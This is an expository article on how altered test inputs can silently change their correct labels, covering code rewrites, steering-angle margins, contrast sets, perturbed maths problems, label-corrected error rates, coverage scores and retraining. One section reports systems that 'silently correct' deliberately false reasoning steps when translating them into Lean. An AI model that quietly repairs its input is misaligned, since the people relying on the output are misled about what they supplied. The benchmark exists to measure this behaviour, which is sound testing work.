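Code rewrites that are meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it. Hort and colleagues wanted to apply published rewrites to C and C++ functions from a dataset that labels each function as vulnerable or not. They took 39 rewrites from the four publications that offered suitable code, applied each one, and read up to 20 of the resulting functions for each. 23 of the 39 rewrites changed what the code did, which left 16 they could use.

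One faulty rewrite moved a variable's declaration inside the loop that used it. This is fine if no code outside the loop uses the variable. In an example from Hort and colleagues, a second loop also used it, so after the rewrite that loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. Another tool renamed variables but did not account for assembly code, a low-level language that some of the functions contained. Hort and colleagues suggest that such cases did not appear in the data for which the original researchers wrote their tools.

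A single error was enough to reject a rewrite, and the researchers could stop reading once they found one, so the result does not mean that 59% of the rewritten functions were wrong. The other 16 rewrites may also be unsafe, because even when all 20 inspected functions are correct, the 95% Wilson interval allows an error rate of up to 16%.

The 16 accepted rewrites changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases. If the labels held, the detector was wrong either before or after the rewrite in each of those cases. If the researchers had trusted the published descriptions and used all 39 rewrites, they could not have distinguished the detectors' errors from the tools' errors.

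In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) tested models that had to write or complete a function from a description of the task, sometimes with part of the code provided. The label was a set of tests that the finished function had to pass, so an edit preserved the label if those original tests still matched the edited description.

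The researchers applied 34 kinds of edit to produce 38,692 altered tasks, then read a sample of 381. A sample of that size is enough to estimate a rate for the whole collection to within about 5 percentage points, but they describe the result only in words. Edits from ReCode, a tool designed for code, generally kept the meaning. Some edits from OpenAttack, a tool designed for ordinary text, damaged it, especially those that replaced words with synonyms or altered single characters. In one description, "moment" became "here and now", which fits poorly in a phrase about a given moment in a sequence of numbers. Only about 82 of the sampled tasks came from OpenAttack, so a rate for that tool alone would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

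Many of these descriptions include examples of the function's input and output. Someone puzzled by "here and now" can work out the intended meaning from the examples, which is a good reason to keep them intact when editing the rest. If an edit renames the function, the tests must call the new name, or a correct solution will fail.

### What compiling, testing and proving establish

Testers can check rewritten code in ways that have no counterpart for photographs or essays. The checks differ greatly in strength.

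| Check | What success establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the new version | The code follows the language's rules, including those on declaring names | It may do something different |
| Running both versions on the same inputs | They gave the same results on those inputs | They may differ on other inputs |
| Proving that the versions are equivalent | They give the same results on every input the proof covers | They may differ in something the proof leaves out, such as running time |

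Compiling is quick and would have caught the loop that used a missing variable. However, functions taken from a larger project may not compile without the rest of it. Compiling also would not catch a rewrite that turned "less than" into "less than or equal to", because both are legal.

Running the two versions side by side can catch that mistake, and a single difference in their results is enough to reject the rewrite. Matching results are weaker evidence, and their strength depends on the inputs. One of Xu and colleagues' rewrites turns a + b into b + a. That is safe for whole numbers, but in many languages the plus sign also joins pieces of text, and "sun" + "day" is not the same as "day" + "sun". Tests that use only numbers would never reveal this. Tests can also miss rare differences. If two versions differ on one input in a thousand, a test of 1,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of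 missing the difference.

A proof can cover every input, but no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. It is more practical to prove once that a rewriting rule is safe under certain conditions. The tool then has to check only those conditions each time it applies the rule. Hort and colleagues recommend a shared collection of rewrites with such proofs. The tester should still compile and run a sample of the rewritten programs, because the program that applies a proven rule can have bugs.

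Proving that two programs return the same results may also not be enough to show that they share a label. Two versions of a password check can accept exactly the same passwords, but one may take slightly longer whenever the first few letters are right. An attacker who measures the time can then guess the password letter by letter, so only the version with the timing difference should be labeled "vulnerable".

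## Tests in which the correct answer changes

Some edits change the correct answer only slightly, or by an amount the tester can calculate. A tester can also choose an edit because it changes the correct answer. None of these tests requires the original label to stay exactly the same.

### A margin for numerical answers

A model that steers a car from camera pictures returns an angle instead of a class. Fog does not change where the road goes, so the correct angle should stay about the same, but a car can safely take the same bend at slightly different angles. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three steering models from a public contest on pictures with fog, rain, blur, small rotations and similar alterations. They did not require identical angles before and after an alteration, because that could cause many false alarms.

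They based the margin on the errors a model makes before any alteration. For n pictures, let θ̂ᵢ be the human label for picture i and θₒᵢ the model's answer. The model's mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)².

The model's answer to the altered picture, θₜᵢ, passes if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

This allows a deviation of up to √(λ · MSE) from the human label, and the tester chooses λ.

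The paper scales the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the car's sharpest turn. One of the models, Rambo, had an MSE of 0.05. With λ = 5, the limit on the squared deviation is 0.25, which allows a deviation of 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. Suppose the human label is 5 degrees to the left, and in fog the model steers 10 degrees to the right. The deviation is 15 degrees, or 0.6, and its square, 0.36, is over the limit, so the test reports a failure. With λ = 8, the limit rises to 0.40 and the same answer passes, although the car is turning the wrong way.

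With λ = 1, the limit equals the model's average squared error on unaltered pictures, so many of those would fail too. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of the unaltered pictures would fail at λ = 1 and 2.5% at λ = 5. The choice of λ had a huge effect on the number of reports from the three models together:

| λ | Margin for Rambo | Simple alterations | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
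| 1 | 5.6° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 12.5° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 17.7° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

With λ = 5, the tests produced 6,339 reports, including those from a further search that combined alterations. Tian and colleagues looked through them and found 130 false alarms (2%). The rate is this low largely because of Rambo's results on foggy images, which accounted for 4,112 of the reports but only 28 of the false alarms. For the simple alterations, 27 of 330 reports were false alarms (8%). Nobody counted the dangerous answers that fell within the margin.

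The margin also grows with the model's error. The least accurate of the three models, Epoch, had an MSE of 0.10, so at λ = 5 it could be 17.7 degrees off and still pass. To compare models, a tester should set one margin in degrees for all of them, based on what is safe on the road in question.

A margin does not help if the alteration changes the correct steering angle a lot. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees changes where the road seems to lead, and nobody has labeled the new scene. Tian and colleagues therefore kept a simple alteration only if the model's MSE on the altered pictures stayed close to its MSE on the originals. This filter removes alterations that change the correct angle, but it also removes those the model handles worst. If a model steered badly in almost every darkened picture, its MSE would rise, the filter would drop darkening from the test, and the failures would go unreported.

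### Calculating the new answer

For some alterations a formula gives the new label. *DeepRoad* (2018), which also deals with driving models, writes this kind of metamorphic relation for a program p as

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i,

where f_I is the change to the input and f_O the matching change to the output. If f_I mirrors a picture of a road, f_O reverses the sign of the steering angle, so a bend that needed 8 degrees to the left now needs 8 degrees to the right. The tester can still allow a margin around the new angle. A model that had simply memorised "8 degrees left" for this stretch of road would pass in rain and fog but fail on the mirrored picture.

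For models that draw a box around each object, the tester can calculate the new correct box from the change made to the picture. Mirroring a picture W pixels wide moves a box with left and right edges at x₁ and x₂ to W − x₂ and W − x₁. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a car between 100 and 180 ends up between 460 and 540. Shifting the picture moves the box by the same amount, though an object that ends up mostly out of view may no longer need a box.

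Rotation is more complicated because the boxes have to stay upright. Suppose a square box fits tightly around a ball and the tester rotates the picture by 45 degrees. An upright box drawn around the four rotated corners has twice the area of the original, but the ball still fits in a box of the original size. If the tester uses the larger box as the new label, a detector's correct box would cover only half of it, and a strict test would count this as an error.

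Mirroring fails when left and right matter. The writing on a stop sign comes out backwards, and a "no left turn" sign becomes a "no right turn" sign, so its label needs a new class as well as a new position. Traffic rules also matter, because in a mirrored photograph from Germany the cars drive on the left. If the model only has to follow its lane, the reversed steering angle is still correct. If it also has to choose a lane, a model built for German roads should move to the right, and the formula would wrongly count that as an error. The tester should leave out pictures with signs, text or junctions, or have people check those pictures' calculated labels.

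Similar rules exist for text. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, the model names the relation between two people or things, and the tester swaps the two. If the relation is symmetrical, like "married to", the answer should stay the same, and 6% of these tests failed. If it is asymmetrical, like "parent of", the answer should become the opposite, and 80% failed, the highest rate in the study. Cho and colleagues list this rule among those that produced many failures and few false alarms. Testing only symmetrical relations would have made the models look far more reliable.

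The second most common requirement in their catalogue, after equality, is that the answer must differ from the original one. This is weaker than requiring the answer to match a calculated label. If an edit turns a 5 into a 6 and the model changes its answer from 5 to 8, the test passes even though 8 is wrong.

### Small edits by people

When no formula gives the new answer, a person can make a small edit that changes the answer and write down the new one. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues did this for ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). A contrast set is a group of labelled inputs close to one seed, usually with a different label. Experts on each dataset judged what counted as close. They worked without seeing a model's answers so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. A model is *consistent* on a set only if it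 gets the seed and every edited version right.

One dataset tests whether a parser can tell which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". The editors changed the phrase to "with great urgency", which belongs to "demanded". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark got both sentences right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it mostly had a fixed preference for one of the two words, regardless of what came after "with". Replacing "local US commanders" with "senior army officers" would not have revealed this, because the correct answer stays the same.

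The edited examples might be harder, so members of the team who had not written them took the tests for four of the datasets. Their accuracy was 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On questions about who or what a passage refers to, it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so harder or faulty questions may partly explain the model's fall on that dataset, from 70.5% to 55.4%.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had workers recruited online do the editing. The workers had to change the text so that a different label was correct, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One edit turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

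Edited text can have patterns of its own. A classifier could tell the edited reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that editors who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that determine a label. That paper is about training data, but a test suite has the same weakness, because a model can pass by looking for "not" if every edit inserts that word.

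### Why a changed label exposes missed failures

Kaushik and colleagues also edited pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model given only the second sentence labeled 69% of the original pairs correctly, because the wording of that sentence often indicated the label. The editors rewrote the first sentence of each pair twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the second sentence unchanged.

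This model's answer cannot change, since it never sees the edited sentence. Where it had been right before, it must be wrong on both new versions. In the other 31% of cases, its answer matches one of the two new labels. Its expected accuracy on the edited pairs is therefore

0.69 × 0 + 0.31 × ½ = 15.5%.

The measured figure was 15.4%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.6%.

If a tester had only paraphrased the first sentences and kept the old labels, the model would have repeated its answer every time and the tester would have found no failures. Robust classifiers passed in the same way, by giving altered digits their original labels. Once the tester records the new label, repeating the old answer counts as a failure.

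In a task with two classes, a model that switched its answer after every edit would pass every test with a changed label, provided it had classified the seeds correctly. A suite therefore needs both edits that change the label and edits that preserve it, ideally made from the same seeds, so that a model can't score well by always switching its answer or by never switching it.

### Maths problems that need a different method

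Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made two variants of each of 279 difficult problems from American high-school competitions. The simple variant usually has different numbers but can be solved with the original method. The hard variant looks just as similar to the original problem, but that method no longer works. Each variant has a new answer, so a model cannot pass by repeating a memorised one.

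In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them are chosen at random. The chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 10 ÷ 120 = 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ways to choose three people in order meet this condition, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant wrong in ten of 20 attempts, and in three of those ten it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one.

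Twelve doctoral students wrote the variants, and a second student checked each answer. The team then reviewed every problem on which the model o1-mini's answer differed from the recorded one. This is an efficient way to find labelling mistakes, but it misses any wrong answer that o1-mini also gave.

The simple variants act as a control. o1-mini scored 94% on the original problems, 95% on the simple variants and 78% on the hard ones, so changing the numbers alone did not lower its accuracy. The drop on the hard variants does not measure how often a model repeated the old method, because those variants also require harder mathematics. All 18 models in the study are now several generations old, so these scores do not describe current models.

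Comparing the wrong answers with the original ones is a more direct measure. Of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard variants, nine matched the original answer, so a test with the old labels would have marked them correct. Huang and colleagues also read 20 of the model's errors and attributed 40% to memorised methods or assumptions, a rough estimate with a 95% interval of about 22% to 61%. Counting only the matching answers misses some of these errors, because a model can follow the old method and get a wrong number that differs from the original answer.

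### Turning true statements into false ones

Gardner and colleagues thought such edits would be very hard to automate, because doing so would usually require a model that could already do the task. Language models can now do many of these tasks. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning into false but plausible ones.

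The systems under test translate such steps into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A faithful translation of a false step must also be false. In one case, the edit changed 2 × 54 = 108 to 2 × 54 = 118, but a system wrote the theorem with 108. Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*. A separate program tries to prove each translation and its negation, so nobody has to read the translations. A system fails if this program proves its translation of a false step.

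Tests that use only correct steps cannot show whether a system silently corrects errors, because there are no errors to correct. Among the systems built for this job, those that handled correct steps best were also the most likely to repair false ones. General-purpose models repaired false steps much less often, but this may be partly because their instructions told them not to correct mistakes and included examples of false statements.

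These tests can raise a false alarm when an edit fails to change the correct answer. For example, a simpler program that edited the steps by fixed rules could turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", which is still true. A faithful system would then produce a true theorem, and the test would wrongly count this as silent correction.

Three models, including GPT-5.2 itself, judged whether GPT-5.2's edits had worked, and on average they accepted 97.8%. People labelled 219 of the items and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an edit that the person accepted, so it does not seem to have favoured its own work. If the other 2.2% of edits did fail, they could add at most 2.2 percentage points to a measured rate of silent correction.

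### What the new labels cost

| Tests | Source of the correct answer | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a margin | Existing label | None per test, apart from reading the reports |
| Mirrored pictures | Formula | None per test, apart from finding pictures where the formula fails |
| Contrast sets | Expert editor | 1–3 minutes per example for most datasets, 15 for grammar |
| Edited film reviews | Online worker | About 5 minutes and $0.65 per edit, plus the researchers' check |
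| Edited sentence pairs | Online worker and three checkers | About 4 minutes and $0.65 per edit, plus $0.45 for checking |
| FaithformBench | GPT-5.2, checked by three models | People checked 219 of 12,784 edits |

FaithformBench appears to have taken the least effort to build for its size, but it started from solutions that human experts had already marked as free of errors. If no one had checked those solutions, some steps labeled correct would have been false before the edit.

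At the rates in the table, 1,000 contrast examples take between 17 and 50 hours, and 1,000 edited reviews take about 83. Having five people label 1,000 altered images, at ten seconds per answer, takes about 14 hours. But if those images are a random sample of the tests the model passed, and the correct label has changed in 1% of them, the labelers will find only about ten missed failures. Every contrast example tests whether the model responds correctly to a change that alters the correct label. Contrast examples can't be used to estimate how many missed failures an existing test suite contains, because the changes editors choose differ from those a generator makes.

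## Correcting failure counts, accuracy and retraining data

To correct a reported error rate, a tester needs people's labels for a sample of the failures and a sample of the passes.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 tests and the model fails 200 of them, for a reported error rate of 20%. People label 100 randomly chosen failures and 100 randomly chosen passes. Each failure in the sample then represents two failures in the suite, and each pass represents eight passes.

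| Result recorded by the test | What people saw | In the sample | In the whole suite | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Seed's label | 60 | 120 | Wrong |
| Failure | The class the model gave | 30 | 60 | Right |
| Failure | A third class | 4 | 8 | Wrong |
| Failure | No label fits | 6 | 12 | No verdict |
| Pass | Seed's label | 97 | 776 | Right |
| Pass | Another class | 2 | 16 | Wrong |
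| Pass | No label fits | 1 | 8 | No verdict |

The model made 120 + 8 + 16 = 144 errors. Twenty tests have no correct answer, which leaves 980. The corrected error rate is

144 ÷ 980 = 14.7%,

and the accuracy on altered inputs is 85.3% instead of 80%. In general, for F reported failures and P reported passes, the estimate is

(F·e₁ + P·e₂) ÷ (F·v₁ + P·v₂).

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of the sampled failures and passes, respectively, that the model got wrong, and v₁ and v₂ are the shares that people could label.

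The 14.7% includes errors on inputs whose correct label changed. A tester who only wants to know how the model handles changes that preserve the label would leave those inputs out, which gives 120 ÷ (120 + 776) = 13.4%.

When a generator searches for failures, the tester must first decide what counts as one test. A search may try thousands of copies of a seed before one fails, and counting the rest as passes would make almost any model look good. One sensible rule is to count only the last copy made from each seed.

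### How certain the estimate is

Both samples are small, so the estimated totals are uncertain. The model was wrong on 64 of the 100 sampled failures, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 108 to 145 errors among all 200 failures. The 100 sampled passes included two missed failures, which gives an interval of 4 to 56 among all 800 passes.

We can combine the intervals by squaring the distance from each estimate to the end of its interval, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives √(19.5² + 11.6²) ≈ 23 errors below the estimate and √(17.5² + 40²) ≈ 44 above it. The suite therefore contains between 121 and 188 errors, an error rate of about 12% to 19%. The reported 20% is just above that range.

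Most of the upward uncertainty in the estimate comes from the passes, because each missed failure in the sample adds eight to the estimate. Labelling is most efficient when it is divided in proportion to each group's size times √(e(1 − e)). In this example that is 200 × 0.48 = 96 for failures and 800 × 0.14 = 112 for passes, so an even split is close to ideal.

### Why checking only the failures favours the model

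Every reported failure already counts as an error, so relabelling failures can remove errors but not add any. If the tester in the example had checked only the failures, the 16 missed failures would still have counted as correct answers, and the error rate would have been 128 ÷ 988 = 13.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues' correction for CIFAR-10 had the same limitation.

The bias is larger than 1.7 points for models that ignore meaningful changes. A second model might make the same 120 errors on inputs that kept their label and give the same answers on those without one, but repeat the old answer on all 84 inputs whose correct label changed.

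| Error rate | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 20.0% | 13.2% |
| After checking only the failures | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| After checking failures and passes | 14.7% | 20.8% |

The second model looks better until someone checks the passed tests, so a tester who corrected only the failures would choose the wrong model. The tester would also be more confident in that choice because people had checked the results.

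### Rankings of generators

Researchers usually compare generators by how many failures they find. In their 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that counted the failures a generator found, but only 18 in which people checked whether the inputs were still valid.

Maryam and colleagues' results for house numbers show how much this can matter. The table gives the number of failures each version of GIFTbench reported with its larger step size, and the number that two raters confirmed still showed the seed's digit. The last column is the total number of search rounds divided by the number of confirmed failures, calculated from the published averages.

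| Generative model | Reported failures | Confirmed failures | Search rounds per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 95 | 4 | 314 |
| GAN | 83 | 15 | 218 |
| VAE | 66 | 8 | 223 |

The diffusion model ranks first by reported failures but last by confirmed ones. It averaged the fewest rounds per seed, 13 against 39 for the GAN. But each of its images took about 1.2 seconds to generate, and each round used 25 images, so it needed more than two and a half hours of image generation per confirmed failure, compared with about ten seconds for the GAN.

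The leader also changed on two of the other four tasks. On pizzas, the GAN had 99 reported failures and the diffusion model had 73, but the raters confirmed 44 for the GAN and 63 for the diffusion model. On MNIST, the VAE led the GAN 99 to 96 in reported failures but trailed it 36 to 42 in confirmed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Repeating the experiment doesn't solve the problem, because a generator that tends to turn 5s into 6s will do so in every run. Mzoughi and colleagues ran each comparison ten times, which evens out random variation in the search.

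### What invalid inputs do to coverage scores

Some test reports also include a coverage score, such as neuron coverage. In 2021, Dola and colleagues studied how invalid inputs affect these scores. They ran three generators, used their own filter, DAIV, to divide the tests into valid and invalid, and measured the coverage of each group and of both together. These are the results for DeepXplore on a house-number network with 2,248 neurons:

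| What the score counts | Valid tests | Invalid tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that were active at least once | 44.4% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Parts of each neuron's normal range, divided into 100 | 30.7% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Outputs above or below the normal range | 1.6% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Outputs above the normal range | 0.7% | 9.1% | 9.3% |

The "normal range" runs from a neuron's lowest to its highest output on the training data. The last two scores increase when outputs fall outside that range, which can easily happen with a picture unlike anything in the training data. Plain neuron coverage was the same for both groups, so it did not help identify the invalid tests.

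Across eight networks, three generators and four scores, the invalid tests scored at least as high as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. The results differed widely between generators. Invalid tests scored at least as high in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore and in 11 of 32 for DLFuzz, five of them ties at zero. The filter accepted none of the tests from the third generator, DeepConcolic, so it had no valid tests that could score higher in any comparison.

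The groups also differed in size, and adding tests of any kind can raise coverage but cannot lower it. In a comparison with 100 DeepXplore tests in each group, the valid tests activated 69.2% of a small digit network's neurons and the invalid tests activated 67.3%. The two groups together activated 80.8%, but adding another 100 valid tests instead might also have raised coverage.

A more serious weakness is that a filter, DAIV, decided which tests were invalid. Riccio and Tonella later showed people DeepXplore images made for the same house-number network. DAIV had rejected 41 of the images on which the raters agreed, but people could read a house number in 31 of those. Many of the tests listed as invalid in the table may therefore have been usable. The experiment is better evidence that unusual inputs raise coverage than that unreadable inputs do.

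Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, had already questioned whether high coverage is worth pursuing. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across the neurons in a layer. They varied this term's weight and other settings to build 2,095 test suites from sets of 100 images. On average, 65% of the altered images fooled the model without the added term, compared with 35% at its highest weight.

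Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of failures in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and a negative correlation in 33. The results were worse for naturalness, measured with automated scores such as FID, with 1 strong positive correlation and 44 negative ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that higher coverage leads to fewer defects and less natural inputs. The claim about defects is a little too strong, because most of the correlations were weak and 36% were positive. Still, coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a test suite will find.

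Both experiments used small networks that are now old, but later work has mostly supported the doubts they raised. Guo and colleagues found 19 empirical studies of coverage published by May 2025. Scores based on neuron outputs generally had little connection with errors on natural inputs, or with a model's robustness or fairness. Some of these scores rose when a test suite contained more classes, so they may reflect its variety. Surprise coverage, which measures how much a network's internal response to an input differs from its responses in training, was better at detecting errors in several studies. But an unreadable image can also be surprising by this measure, so this score also needs tests whose labels people have checked.

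### Retraining on altered inputs

Developers often add failed tests to the training data and retrain the model. If these tests keep their seeds' labels, they will be mislabelled more often than the suite as a whole. In the worked example, the seed's label is wrong for about 10% of all tests but 40% of the failures.

The 2026 paper *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* treats typing errors and wrong labels as separate kinds of noise. Its example is a restaurant review that calls the food terrible, which can be given typing errors or have its label changed to "positive". A misspelt review with the right label can teach a model to cope with misspellings, but the wrong label teaches it that "terrible" is praise.

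Several recent papers measure the effect of wrong labels, but not on the output of test generators. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) used an automatic audit to find examples in image datasets that were likely mislabeled, removed them and retrained the models. Accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The gains were largest, at 28 to 47 points, when 60% of the labels were wrong. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) found that models retrained on altered images were 6 to 10 points less accurate on such images when the labels came from a fallible AI model than when the true labels were used.

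Adversarial training may worsen the effect of wrong labels. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, argues that if a normal clip is labeled "anomaly", adversarial training exaggerates the clip's normal features. The label still doesn't match the clip, which can keep the model from learning properly. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, conclude from theory that when some labels are wrong, adding altered copies of the training examples can amplify the uncertainty in what the model learns.

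Retraining with old labels can also teach a model to ignore changes that matter, such as the stroke that turns a 5 into a 6. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes two earlier methods that try to prevent such problems by changing the labels. KD-AT-Auto replaces the original label with a mixture of that label and a model's prediction. HAT is meant to keep the model from extending a class too far in some directions. It doubles the size of a change and labels the result with the class that the image most easily turns into. Neither method uses human judgments of what the image shows, so the new labels can also be wrong.

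It can be reasonable to tolerate some wrong labels in training. A model learns from many examples at once, so the correct labels can outweigh a few mistakes, and a developer can measure afterwards whether retraining helped. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports gains from retraining on generated driving scenes. The overlap between the regions the model marked and the correct ones rose from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original test pictures, and from 72.45% to 80.32% on altered ones. The gain on the original pictures is smaller but more convincing, because a model that had learned the generator's labelling mistakes could score higher on altered pictures with the same mistakes. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) found that images generated without using the correct answers to guide the search were still effective for retraining a network that analyses pictures of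 Mars.

Correct labels can outnumber wrong ones in the training data as a whole but not among images of a particular kind. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so 60 ordinary 6s with the label "5" would make up only 1% of the 6s. But if a faint grey stroke turned all 60 from 5s into 6s, they may be the only such images in the training data, and all of them would have the wrong label. The model could then learn to ignore faint strokes without losing accuracy on the ordinary test set, which contains no such digits. Guo and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on inputs that had caused errors made models more fragile.

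Correct labels do not cancel the effect of wrong ones on a reported score. In the worked example, the 60 false alarms add 6 percentage points to the reported error rate.

A developer can often check every failure before retraining. If five people each labelled all 200 at ten seconds per answer, the work would take under three hours in total. In the example, the developer would keep about 120 old labels, correct 68 and discard 12 images. The corrected images are worth keeping because they help the model learn which changes matter. The developer should test the retrained model on altered inputs that people have labelled, made from seeds outside the training data.

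### What a test report should state

Guo and colleagues name the lack of standard evaluation methods as a major obstacle to comparing studies. With the following details, readers can at least repeat the corrections above:

- the model and task, how the tester chose the seeds, and how many seeds the model misclassified before any change
- the generator, its settings and time limit, what counts as one test, and whether the perturbation limit applies to the total distance from the seed
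- the number of tests, reported failures and reported passes
- how many failures and passes people labelled, what they were asked, how many raters saw each input and how often they disagreed
- how many inputs in each sample kept their label, changed to another class or had no label, and whether the model was right
- the corrected error rate with its uncertainty, next to the uncorrected one
- for any coverage score, whether it includes tests with unchecked labels
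- for any retraining, who or what supplied the labels, and the results on new inputs labelled by people
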